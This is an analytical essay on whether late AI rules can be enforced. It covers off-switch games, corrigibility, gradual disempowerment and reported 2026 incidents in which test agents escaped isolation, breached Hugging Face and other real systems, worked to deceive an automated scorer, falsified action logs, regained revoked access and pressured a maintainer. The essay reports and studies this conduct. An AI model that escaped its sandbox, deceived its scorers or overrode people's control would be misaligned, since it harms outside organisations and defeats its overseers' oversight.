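The second argument applies even if the system isn't hostile. Aguirre compares people overseeing a superintelligence to a chief executive who experiences time at one-fiftieth the speed of a rapidly growing company. One week for the executive is almost a year for the staff. Even loyal employees would have to make nearly all the decisions, and the executive could at best approve summaries of what had already happened. At the same ratio, the 30 minutes that OpenAI allows its staff to rule out a false alarm would be like 25 hours for the system.

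Aguirre's third argument is that the circumstances of development work against careful control. Companies and countries are racing, businesses save money by delegating more to AI, and systems may spread on their own. Ordinary law could address much of this, though it could not change a difference in thinking speed. The argument therefore counts more against control on the present course than against control in general. Aguirre accepts that control might be technically possible in theory if developers used formally verified systems (systems with mathematical proofs about their behaviour) and expanded their capability gradually.

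*Regulating AI Agents* (2026), a paper by legal scholars, raises a more modest version of the same worry. It notes that overseers would struggle to monitor and override agents that work at superhuman speed and scale, particularly when many agents interact. Kill switches and rollbacks may also fail because some actions are irreversible. These problems can arise even if an agent isn't trying to evade oversight.

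An AI system's speed is a weaker objection to rules that take effect automatically. A permission that caps an agent's spending at $1,000 works as fast as the agent does, and so does software that disconnects a server when traffic looks abnormal. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* accepts that such controls can relieve human supervisors, provided they still limit the system when conditions change. People would have to design and test these controls beforehand, so a rule adopted late would help here only if the tools to enforce it already existed.

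Control can also be partial. Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that people cannot *fully* control advanced AI. Governments don't fully control banks or armies either, and most laws are meant to achieve less than that. Whether partial control would be enough depends on how much damage one failure could do. When a government fails to control a bank, it can usually repair the damage. If a failure to control an AI system meant that nobody could correct it again, partial control might only delay that loss of control.

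### Does the incentive depend on design?

Omohundro defined his drives as tendencies that will be present "unless explicitly counteracted". That qualification allows the strong reply that whether a system has a reason to resist depends on what objective its designers gave it and how certain they made it of that objective.

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) gives this reply a mathematical form. In the game, a robot can take an action without consulting the human, propose the action and wait, or switch itself off. If it waits, the human either lets it proceed or switches it off. The robot's goal is to do what is good for the human, but only the human knows for certain what that is.

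Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2, and being off is worth 0. Acting at once is worth 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4. If the robot waits, a human with perfect judgement allows the action if it is good and switches the robot off if it is bad, so waiting is worth 0.8 × 10 = 8, and the robot does better by leaving its off switch alone. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that a robot like this never gains by disabling the switch when the human is rational, and that it strictly prefers to wait if it thinks the action could turn out either way.

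*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) extends the model to a human who chooses wrongly with probability e. Waiting is then worth 0.8 × (1 − e) × 10 − 0.2 × e × 20 = 8 − 12e. This is better than acting at once, which is worth 4, only if e is below one third.

The limit of one third applies to a robot that expects to be wrong one time in five. As the robot becomes more confident, the human has to be better to be worth asking:

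| Robot's confidence that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Human error rate below which waiting is better |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 4 | 33% |
| 95% | 8.5 | 9.5% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 2% |

As a system becomes more capable, it is likely to become more confident, and the human reviewing its plans is likely to make more mistakes because the plans are harder to understand. Both changes weaken its reason to defer to the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not offer its passenger an off switch. A far more capable system might come to treat an official reviewing its plans as the car should treat the toddler.

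If the system's confidence is justified, bypassing the official is better for people, by the model's definition of better, but that confidence may be misplaced. Suppose a robot is 99% sure of actions that are good only 80% of the time, and the human overseeing it errs 10% of the time. The robot acts at once and gets an average payoff of 4, when waiting for the human would have brought 6.8. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues warn designers that an overconfident agent will be hard to correct and an underconfident one will be ineffective. A company selling agents will notice ineffectiveness much sooner than overconfidence, so commercial pressure probably pushes towards overconfidence.

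The paper also acknowledges that in its model the robot can learn what people want only from the human's decision about the switch. If the robot could find out another way, it might disable the switch, collect the information and then decide for itself.

*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In its example, an assistant has code for deleting files. The user knows whether her operating system is old or new, and the assistant knows which of the two the code fits. New code crashes an old system, while old code fails harmlessly on a new one. If the assistant always asks before running the code, the average payoff is 1, because a user with the old system refuses everything, including code that would have worked. If the assistant asks only about new code and runs old code without permission,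 the average rises to 1.75.

Even when the user is perfectly rational and the assistant wants exactly what she wants, the assistant's best policy is sometimes to act without her approval. Garber and colleagues also show that an assistant that knows everything the user knows never needs to ask, and that giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. The second result is awkward for regulators, who would expect transparency to help. Because an aligned assistant may skip approval, an inspector who sees only that behavior can't tell whether the system is misaligned.

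One could instead design a system to accept correction regardless of how good its overseers' judgement is. Researchers call this property corrigibility, and a corrigible system would let people shut it down, correct it or modify it. Nayebi (2026) presents this as a more neutral target than trying to specify all human values. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) points out that corrigibility would be strange in a superintelligence, which would be accepting constraints it could overcome. If the system accepts them because its designers gave it the right values, the designers must already have solved the problem of giving it values. The paper also considers a system that decides to accept correction because human trust is useful to it. That might work, but presumably only while the trust remains useful.

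People who insist on a system that does only what they can understand and approve may give up benefits it could have provided. In *Ant Aligned Humans*, Conitzer imagines humans who do what ants would want, in terms of the ants' own concepts. In one version, the humans never learn how to keep a disease from spreading, although they could have. Some people will loosen oversight to get such benefits.

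Resistance isn't inevitable, because a system can be designed to accept correction. But this doesn't by itself make rules effective if they are introduced once the system is highly capable, because by then a government can change the design only by ordering the company to retrain the system. The company can easily carry out that order if the system already accepts correction, but a system that doesn't will have the most reason to resist this kind of order.

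### Which premises do critics reject?

Many critics reject the first premise, that the system pursues long-range goals. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *The fantasies around "basic AI drives"* (2018), a blog post from Utrecht University, objects to the picture of AIs as goal-seekers for which the end always justifies the means. Whether a particular system fits that picture is an empirical question, as proponents mostly agree. In the Center for AI Policy interview, Cohen said that his argument covers one category of agents and doesn't predict which kinds people will build. An agent in this category forms hypotheses at least as well as people do, acts rationally under uncertainty, can't rule out that tampering with the source of its reward would benefit it, and can experiment without losing much. Cohen thinks such an agent would probably attempt a takeover if it could succeed.

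Cohen thinks other designs would be much safer. A system that purely imitates people should act about as competently as the people it imitates, even if predicting them takes superhuman ability. He also proposes an agent that works in a sealed room and cares only about the reward it gets before the door opens. Nothing it does to the outside world can affect that reward, so it has no reason to interfere with the outside world. But it couldn't interact quickly with the economy, which is a serious drawback for a company that wants to sell the agent's work.

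Aguirre also thinks people can avoid building the dangerous kind of system. The *Executive summary* of his earlier essay, *Keep the Future Human*, attributes the danger to the combination of high autonomy, broad generality and high intelligence, and recommends powerful tools that lack at least one of the three. *Against Agents as an Approach to Aligned Transformative AI*, a short forum post written in half an hour, argues similarly that transformative AI does not seem to require agents. That may be true, but it is only slightly reassuring because companies want agents. Cohen described the language models of 2024 as weak reinforcement learners whose strength came from imitating human text. Developers have since put far more effort into reinforcement learning, so the first premise is probably closer to the truth now.

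The fourth premise requires a large gap in capability, but arguments for it often concern systems more capable than those defined here. Aguirre's case, for example, is about superintelligence. A highly capable system, as defined here, might only match skilled people, and it would face thousands of them, along with the other AI systems they use and their physical control over buildings and power lines. Even if it outperformed any one official, it might not outperform a state. Cohen observed that the capability a system needs to escape control depends on the world it is in, and that people could change that world so that escape requires more capability. This supports the case for governance, including some late governance, because a government can keep securing data centres and networks after a system exists.

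Using AI systems to police other AI systems might close part of the gap. Cohen doubts that this works with reinforcement learners, because a stronger agent that seized control of the reward process could offer its overseers more reward than people ever would. Collusion would then require only that one agent take over and the others do nothing. This is a real problem if the overseers also maximise reward, but much less of one if they are imitators or simple detection programs, which don't seek reward.

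Finally, the argument assumes that "the system" is a single agent with one set of goals. A developer may run thousands of copies of a model at once, give them different tasks, and replace the model within months. A copy might gain nothing from another copy's escape and could even report it, which would make a conspiracy hard to keep secret. Bostrom suggested in 2012 that software agents able to swap memories and skills might be less like a society of distinct persons than a "functional soup", in which it would make more sense to count goals than individuals. Being numerous helps the copies if they share a goal, since any left running can still pursue it, but it helps the overseers if each copy cares only about its own task. Training largely determines which of these is true, and nobody can tell which from how capable the model is.

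## What do the incidents of 2026 show about control?

In July 2026, more than a thousand AI agents that OpenAI was testing found a way to contact one another, and several hundred of them broke into another company's computers. Within weeks, Anthropic and the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that agents in their own tests had also attacked real organisations. Nobody intended these attacks. They are the best evidence so far on the premises of the undermining argument and on whether copies of a model would report each other. But in all three cases, the testers had switched off some of the usual safeguards.

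### The break-in at Hugging Face

On 7 July, OpenAI began running ExploitGym, a test of how well AI agents can exploit weaknesses in software, with tens of thousands of agents at once. OpenAI meant to keep the agents apart and off the internet. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 of them turned a shared internal service into a message board and posted more than 70,000 messages and files there by 13 July. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets. Roughly 95% of the agents involved ran on an internal research model that OpenAI had trained to be very persistent, and the rest ran on the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol.

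Many of these agents had impossible tasks. They had to retrieve a hidden piece of text by exploiting a particular weakness that, in their case, could not give them access to it. Within hours, agents on the message board had worked out the text by other means. They expected an automated scorer to read the record of their work and reject any answer obtained in the wrong way, so they spent days trying to deceive it and searched Hugging Face largely for clues about it. OpenAI ran no such check, and as far as METR could tell, the agents could have received full marks by submitting the text immediately.

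OpenAI's technical report describes the motive differently, as an attempt to find or steal solutions. METR's version is more convincing because the agents on the board already had a way to get the answers. An automated analysis of 100 agents that joined at the peak of the attack classified about 60 as mainly targeting the scorer and about 30 as mainly targeting solutions or other agents' work. METR did not have time to check those classifications in detail.

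The agents divided up the work. One sent out hundreds of assignments, and others recruited volunteers for experiments that would probably ruin the volunteers' own tasks but might teach the group something. Between 11 and 13 July, agents ran their own commands on 41 of the units that process datasets for Hugging Face and downloaded four private code repositories. They went from controlling one unit to having administrator-level access in several parts of the company's infrastructure in less than 13 hours.

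Early accounts were fairly mild about what the agents understood. A Hugging Face employee who worked on the company's post-mortem said in Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things" and had behaved somewhat cautiously. A month later, METR reported that agents had often written in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One justified continuing by writing "task impossible, peers doing it". Over 90% of the 533 agents that had been active on the board for some hours before the attack quickly joined in.

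Some agents objected. One called the activity malicious and stayed out of it, and another vetoed a plan to email a real researcher because it considered this social engineering. But none of the agents alerted a human, and METR's search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six that had considered doing so. This gives developers little reason to expect that copies of a model will report each other, although OpenAI had trained the research model to collaborate with other agents and had given it no obvious way to report them.

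### Who noticed, and how long did it take?

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. It locked the agents out on 13 July and announced on 16 July that an autonomous AI agent had attacked it. It also went to the police without knowing who was responsible, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. Hugging Face later reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). On 17 July, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as an ordinary customer, whether the attack had affected its data. On 20 July, while investigating a separate alert about its internal systems, OpenAI found the connection to its own agents.

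OpenAI had warnings for weeks before the Hugging Face breach. By its account, an agent first messaged other agents on 12 May, during training, and an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet around 26 May. When a security tool raised an alert on 27 June, the staff on call traced it to an ExploitGym run and advised that there was no need to stop. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed the shared service, and OpenAI then found that agents had taken administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt the service, blocked the routes the agents had used and resumed cyber tests on 7 July, but agents were back on the internet the next day. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) summarises this as a failure both to notice signs and to act on them. The failure to act seems more serious, because better detection would not have helped staff who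 saw the activity and did not think it important enough to stop.

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to review its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), which Anthropic published on 30 July, describes a review of 141,006 test runs. In six of those runs, Claude models had broken into real systems, which belonged to three outside organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the connection open.

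Claude Opus 4.7 was responsible for four of the six runs, all against one company, and got into a database containing several hundred rows of real data. Claude Mythos 5 put malicious software in a public library that programmers use, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. An internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one. The earliest incident was in April. Anthropic had found all three by 24 July and began notifying the organisations on 27 July. It managed to reach two of them, and neither had noticed anything.

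AISI reacted much more quickly when agents took unsanctioned action during its cybersecurity tests. Staff noticed unusual data leaving AISI's systems on 28 July. They began an investigation within an hour, according to Cyber Daily, and ended the tests. AISI had run a cybersecurity challenge 122 times, and in 10 of those runs an agent acted against real people or organisations without authorisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing* reports that AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing* (Dunton, 2026) describes how agents tried to get malicious code into an open-source project and invented online identities to pressure its maintainer. AISI's technical paper, quoted by Willison (2026), dates the activity to 25–28 July and states that the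 attempts failed and did no known harm.

The longest precisely dated delay was in Australia. On 18 June, an AI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme, and nobody told the government until 10 September.

| Case | Attack or access began | Who found out, and when | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 11 July | OpenAI, 20 July | 9 days |
| Anthropic's three cases | April (the earliest) | Anthropic, 24 July | Roughly three months |
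| AISI | 25 July | AISI, 28 July | 3 days |
| Medicare portal | 18 June | Australian government, 10 September | 84 days |

Outsiders noticed first only in the Hugging Face case. In Anthropic's cases, neither the developer nor the victims it could reach noticed anything until somebody went back and read the records. This is worse for a government than learning from a victim, because it can't order anyone to stop an activity that nobody has noticed.

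Neither Anthropic's six runs (about one in 23,500) nor AISI's ten (about one in 12) give a general rate of misbehaviour. Anthropic counted only successful break-ins across many kinds of test, and in most of these a model may never have encountered a real system. AISI also counted failed attempts, and all its agents had internet access.

### Can tests still reveal what a model would do?

The worry behind the treacherous turn is that a model that knows it is being tested will behave well only until the test ends. Anthropic's cases include the opposite error, in which a model treated real systems as part of a test and attacked them.

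Early in its run, Mythos 5 wrote that publishing the software would be "NOT okay" if the internet was real. It then persuaded itself that it was in a simulation, partly because the computers gave the year as 2026, and it never reconsidered. The other two models eventually concluded that their targets were real. The internal research model then stopped, but Opus 4.7 carried on in all four of its runs, in two cases after reasoning that the real company must be part of the exercise.

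Anthropic thinks this pattern is consistent with newer models behaving better, because the most recent model was the one that stopped, but it warns against concluding much from three uncontrolled cases. AISI's results are another reason for caution, because Mythos 5 took nearly all the unsanctioned actions in those tests despite being newer than Opus 4.7. However, the published totals don't show how many of the 122 runs used each model.

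If testers tell a model it is in a simulation, they can measure how well it hacks, but they learn little about whether it would hack a real company. A model that would never knowingly do so might still attack a company it believes is fictional. The result is even harder to interpret if the model has learned to doubt such statements. Testers would need to know what the model believed about its situation, and at present the main way to find out is to read its reasoning.

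### Reading a model's reasoning

Current models write out their reasoning before they act, in text called a chain of thought. Investigators relied on this text in both the OpenAI and Anthropic cases. METR's findings about motive come mostly from it, as does the evidence that Opus 4.7 knew its target was real.

The ExploitGym agents were surprisingly open in their chains of thought about plans to tamper with the records of their actions. At least 20% of the agents in METR's dataset showed a clear interest in doing so, and about 7% of the transcripts contained actions that agents had successfully falsified, all in small trials. The agents seemed uninterested in hiding their reasoning. METR suggests this may be because OpenAI tries to avoid training its models on their chains of thought, which would give the models little reason to worry about who reads them. If so, a developer that began to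 penalize bad thoughts in training could lose its best evidence of such plans.

Agents also tried to get past automated security checks at both companies, but METR found only rare and weak signs that they tried to deceive people. In the clearest examples, agents attached harmless-looking descriptions to malicious files at Hugging Face. The lack of stronger signs is some evidence against the idea that the agents were already hiding from their overseers, as the treacherous turn would require.

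OpenAI claims that the automated monitors it now uses to read its models' reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible given how openly the agents wrote, but the company made the estimate after it knew what to look for. An alert also might not have prevented the break-in, because OpenAI's staff had let an earlier ExploitGym run continue after an alarm.

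Even when the reasoning is legible, there can be too much of it for people to read. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of a word), so the investigators had to have other AI agents do most of the reading. Those agents produced over a thousand pages of analysis, made mistakes that took people some time to catch, and tended to adopt the point of view of the agent they were reading about. They also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. METR did not catch the model lying, but is not confident that it would have noticed a lie.

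The reasoning is also becoming harder to read. METR marked some fragments from the July agents as unclear, and OpenAI's next model, GPT-6 Astra, writes less readable reasoning than earlier models did. A monitor that looks for explicit plans to cheat will find fewer of them in such text, whether or not the model cheats less. Governments that plan to rely on such monitoring for late rules should not assume it will work as well on the systems those rules cover.

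### How far do the incidents support the undermining argument?

One of METR's investigators, writing in a personal capacity on the blog Planned Obsolescence, called the Hugging Face attack "a major warning shot" and thought it might be the last one people get. The facts supporting this view are serious. Agents went beyond their limits without instruction, cooperated on a large scale and got further than they could have alone. OpenAI closed the routes they were using, but later agents found another within about two days.

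The attack also fits the claim that ordinary goals can lead a system to acquire resources. The agents' only assigned goal was to pass a test. Of the 100 agents METR analyzed, 66 showed a general interest in shared infrastructure or credentials, and many had no clear idea how access to Hugging Face would help them.

It even fits the simple calculation that if compliance is worth nothing, any chance of success makes defiance the better choice. OpenAI reports that 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks (22%) have never been solved by any model, so an agent given one of them could gain nothing by following the rules. These tasks made up 93% of those discussed on the message board, which means that an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one.

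A less alarming explanation for the same behaviour is that the agents may have been repeating habits that had earned rewards before, without any strategic reasoning about power. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded cheating and the use of unauthorised tools, and that both became more common as training went on. The research model had also trained during the weeks when an earlier message board existed. The difference matters for governance because a developer can try to train away a bad habit, whereas an incentive that follows from almost any goal would return in the next model. The published evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, and both could be partly true.

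The incidents give little support to the premise about long-range goals. The agents pursued a test score for a few days, and some ended their own runs early to get information for others. A system that valued its own survival would be unlikely to do that, although copies that share a goal could lose a few and still pursue it. Anthropic saw no sign of a model pursuing a goal of its own, and none of its models tried to copy itself elsewhere. But METR's inquiry did not cover whether the OpenAI agents would have done something worse in other circumstances.

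Critics can point to the test conditions, which excuse the agents' behaviour more in some cases than in others. In Anthropic's cases, the environment was misconfigured, and the models used an open connection they had been told was absent. According to the legal news service Out-Law, AISI gave its agents internet access on purpose and did not tell them what was forbidden there. AISI's *Incident Report* describes the conditions as deliberately permissive, but Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that the agents' behaviour was more severe than AISI had anticipated. The excuse is weakest for OpenAI, whose agents had been instructed to use only one method and exploited previously unknown flaws to get out. The company accepts that they took actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks".

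OpenAI also found in early experiments that the instructions and software used in its public products can reduce this kind of behaviour more than a hundredfold. This is more reassuring for customers than it is about internal deployment, where the developer decides which safeguards to leave on.

METR found that the agents were mainly trying to understand the scorer, which makes hostility towards people an unlikely motive. This only partly defends their behaviour, because the agents thought the scorer enforced the rules and were studying it in order to deceive it. A system trying to undermine a regulator would begin in much the same way.

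The best evidence that people kept some control is that they could still stop the systems. OpenAI halted the ExploitGym runs on 20 July and all training and use of the research model by 25 July, and later pauses also held. But nobody has explained what ended most of the attack itself. Early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators METR had identified, stopped at the same moment. METR thinks some outside process shut them down but does not know what it was. Hugging Face then locked out the remaining agents.

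Together, the incidents support the claim that capable agents can break rules faster than people notice, but they are much weaker evidence that such agents will actively resist correction.

### Has any system resisted a legal order?

No published account of these incidents documents an AI system resisting a legal order. This is weak evidence that systems would comply, because the accounts describe no court or regulator giving an order that a system could have resisted. The June export order met no reported resistance, but it was a poor test of whether systems would comply. Developers also hold most of the evidence. OpenAI set the period that METR could examine and could remove confidential material from METR's report, although METR states that it withheld nothing important without saying so.

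The closest thing to a test came when people took away agents' access. Some agents locked out of Hugging Face wrote that they would wait, or posted on the message board that a password no longer worked. But on 19 July, agents running on a different internal model found material that earlier agents had left in OpenAI's systems and used it to regain administrator access. Both groups were responding to technical barriers, and there is no sign that they connected those barriers with a legal authority.

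An order could also fail without any resistance. By 23 July, OpenAI's staff had reported that everything running on the research model's family had been shut down and its weights locked away. Six days later, they found another version still in use and shut it down too.

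## Could AI change the institutions that make and enforce the rules?

Rules introduced after AI becomes highly capable could also fail without any system escaping or defying an order. Legislators could lose the will to restrict a model, or the government could come to rely on it so heavily that nobody dares turn it off, even if every copy stays on its developer's servers. AI might weaken institutions by persuading the people in them, by helping companies outmanoeuvre them legally, or by making them less dependent on the public. There is good evidence that AI can persuade people, although it comes from experiments on members of the public. The evidence for the other two mechanisms is weaker.

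### Persuading the people who decide

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI systems with human persuaders in 18,978 text conversations with 6,923 people. In the first three of its four experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy position from 0 to 100, chatted for about 14 minutes with an AI system or a person who tried to change their mind, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI system about something unrelated.

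The human persuaders had incentives to try hard, including prizes of up to £1,000 for all except the ordinary online workers. The debaters, four of them world champions, chose the issues and had about eight hours of paid research time. They later returned for coaching, where they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Number | Rise in agreement over control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
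|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 132 | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 87 | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The last lead comes from a comparison within the coaching experiment alone, so it doesn't add up in quite the same way as the others.

The AI systems seem to have won by writing more. They wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. The number of checkable claims in a conversation predicted how persuasive it was, whether or not the claims were accurate, and participants mostly could not tell which were false.

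In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI raised the average donation by 21 pence compared with the control group. Canvassers from a firm that had spent years raising money for the charity raised it by 7 pence.

When the researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation.

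None of this shows that an AI system could talk a legislature out of a law. Legislators must consider their public positions, party leaders, advisers and voters, and they usually hear from opponents as well. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, whereas much political influence depends on relationships. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes how the US government agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chips to approved Chinese customers after months of lobbying by its chief executive, who had cultivated a close relationship with President Trump. An AI system could have drafted his arguments but not built that relationship for him.

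Persuasion that fades can still affect legislation, because a legislator has to hold an opinion only until the vote, and the law stays in force afterwards. Officials who read written submissions are probably more exposed than senior politicians, because their work is more like the experiment. An agency could impose page limits, much as the researchers limited the AI, but a page limit would not stop someone from sending ten thousand separate submissions.

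Hackenburg and colleagues also point out that influence could go to whoever supplies the AI, even if everyone has equal access to it, because the supplier can decide which positions its models will argue for. In a dispute over AI regulation, the supplier would be one of the companies facing regulation.

### Finding the gaps in the rules

A company can obey every word of a rule and still defeat its purpose, though finding a way to do so used to require expensive lawyers. In *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026) tested whether an AI model would learn to do this without being asked. They took 32 real regulations whose loopholes legislators or regulators had later closed, removed the corrections, and turned the original rules into simulated environments. When they trained a fairly small, openly available model to get the best outcome within those rules,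 it rediscovered 61% of the loopholes.

After each success, the researchers patched the loophole and continued the training. The model kept finding subtler loopholes, and the process did not stabilize. Safeguards helped little, because models tend to refuse openly harmful requests and this request was only for a good result.

Even without the special training, the model found 54% of the loopholes when it was sampled many times on the same budget. A company therefore wouldn't need a frontier model or a research team to start looking. But these loopholes were well known and documented, so the model may have recalled some of them from its training data. To test for this, Liu and colleagues also built 40 environments with invented rules. The model found exploitable strategies there too, although another AI model did the judging.

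A more serious limitation is that the simulation had no court. A strategy counted if it broke none of the written rules, whereas a real judge can consider what a rule is for. Many countries have general anti-avoidance rules that let tax authorities disregard an arrangement whose main purpose is to avoid tax. Such rules make loopholes less valuable, but they leave honest companies less certain about what they may do.

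Governments have other advantages because they set the rules for disputes with companies. They can demand documents and sworn testimony, decide which court hears a case, and impose deadlines. They can also require a licence for an activity, so that a company with a clever interpretation of the rules has to get it approved before acting on it. Perhaps most importantly, they can decide whether a system stays off during a dispute. Delay hurts the company if the system is off, but if it keeps running, the company gains from every extra motion its AI can write, because judges can't read any faster than before.

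These powers help only if a government uses them. According to Lau and colleagues, the US Commerce Department issued an interim rule on 16 November to close a loophole that let Chinese developers rent restricted chips in overseas data centres. Lawmakers had known about remote access since at least January, when the House passed its bill on the subject. An AI system that found loopholes faster would not have shortened the delay, because this loophole was easy to find and the time was spent deciding to close it.

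### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could permanently lose control of their institutions even if no AI system ever tried to take it. Their argument has six steps:

1. Economies, cultures and states currently serve people fairly well, but nothing guarantees that they will.
2. They do so partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because they need people's work and thought.
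3. If AI does that work instead, people lose influence of both kinds.
4. Where institutions already reward things that are bad for people, AI may pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Institutions affect one another, so a company that no longer needs workers can use its wealth to change the law.
6. If enough institutions go wrong together, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes.

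A government needs its citizens to pay taxes, staff its offices and serve in its police and army. Even a dictator has to avoid angering soldiers too much, because they can refuse to fire on a crowd. Kulveit and colleagues think this dependence may do more than elections to keep states responsive to citizens. Their main historical comparison is with rentier states, which live on oil or similar income and can be less responsive to citizens because they need less from them.

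No one has to intend the result. A firm that keeps people in charge of every decision loses business to one that doesn't, and a country that is slow to automate its army worries about others that move faster. People also have less reason to learn skills they expect AI to take over, which makes the change harder to reverse.

Rules also cost a government more to impose once it depends on AI. Suppose a government gets 5% of its revenue from AI companies and the businesses that cannot run without them. An order that stops them all for a month would cost it about 0.4% of a year's revenue. If their share grows to 60%, the same order would cost 5%, and the officials who must sign it may depend on the same systems to do their jobs. The government would then have much less reason to give the order, even though it would still have the legal power to do so.

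Kulveit and colleagues argue that taxing AI profits and giving the money to the public would only move the problem, because citizens who live on payments from the state have less leverage over it than citizens who fund it, and the state gains leverage over them. They propose measuring how much influence people still have, requiring human oversight of critical decisions, and making democratic processes faster. They expect limits on AI's influence to be mostly stopgaps, because the more such limits cost, the stronger the incentive to get round them. They say nobody has a concrete, plausible plan for stopping the loss of human influence.

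### Would people really lose power?

*How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on legal responsibility for AI agents, replies that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI. This is a good reply as long as votes control what the state does. Kulveit and colleagues worry about a later stage, when politicians still win elections but rely on AI to tell them which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean.

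The comparison with oil states is also weaker than it looks. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and has remained one, which suggests that strong institutions can outlast the conditions that produced them. But Norway still needs its people's work, so it doesn't show what would happen in a state that no longer needed it.

*Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of gradual scenarios, notes that they assume uninterrupted progress in AI. That assumption is doubtful if the early stages cause enough unemployment or anger for governments to step in. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* adds that dependence and delegation amount to permanent disempowerment only if people have also lost every realistic means of restoring their influence. By that standard, a country could hand most of its administration to AI without being permanently disempowered, provided it could take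 the work back.

A separate question is whether AI systems that gain power would take it from people. *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* (Bales, 2024) examines this for systems that actively seize power, and distinguishes the power to do things from power over others. A researcher who cures cancer gains wealth, and so the power to do more, but her patients gain too. Most goals give an AI system a reason to want the power to do things, but gaining it wouldn't necessarily leave people with less.

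People would lose out if the system took resources they need, such as land, or controlled them against their interests. Bales names three forms of loss: domination, when AI systems hold illegitimate power over people; incapacitation, when people can no longer build good lives; and disenfranchisement, when people no longer influence the course of civilisation. Disenfranchisement matters most for late rules, because people could be rich and safe yet unable to get a law enforced.

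Bales doubts that AI systems would always have reason to dominate people. They may gain more from trade than from force, which invites retaliation. A weak system could not dominate anyone, and an extremely strong one might gain little from human labour and have little reason to fear human anger. He concludes that the most radical kinds of disempowerment would require extremely powerful AI, and he thinks the case for expecting this is speculative.

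*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (2026) gives a less optimistic account of trade. An AI system's gains from trading with people approach zero as it stops needing them, so trade stops protecting people at about the point when they most need protection. Even a system that isn't hostile could outbid people for land and energy. The paper accepts that people keep leverage if they control chips and data centres, because the system still needs these. This is a reason for governments to keep control of computing hardware even if they have no immediate use for it.

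*Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) suggests that humanity might keep control of the things it cares about without directly controlling AI. That could be true of food, health and safety, but it is harder to see how it could apply to the ability to change the rules, since a rule about AI is useless if nobody can make the AI follow it.

### AI acting for itself, and people using AI

An AI system that influences institutions for its own ends is a different problem from a president or a company that uses AI to stay in power. The closest example of the first problem in 2026 was a small one, in which agents in AISI's tests tried and failed to pressure a software maintainer. If a system tried the same with a regulator, exposing the attempt might be enough to end it, because the regulator and the public would share an interest in stopping it.

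People who use AI to entrench themselves can be sued, voted out or imprisoned, but they may control the police and the courts. Their AI systems may also be working as intended, in which case tests for misalignment would not detect a problem. An army or tax office staffed by obedient AI would also have no officials who might refuse an unlawful order. Better control of AI systems therefore makes misalignment easier to address but could help people entrench themselves.

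Ordinary managers could bring about gradual disempowerment by making reasonable decisions to save money, so a court would have no obvious person to stop. This could happen even if no AI system schemes and nobody tries to become a dictator.

### The 2026 midterm elections

The US midterms of November 2026 gave mixed evidence, mostly against the idea that the AI industry's growing wealth was already weakening institutions' will to regulate it. AI companies and investors spent heavily on the elections, but voters became more hostile to AI as its use spread.

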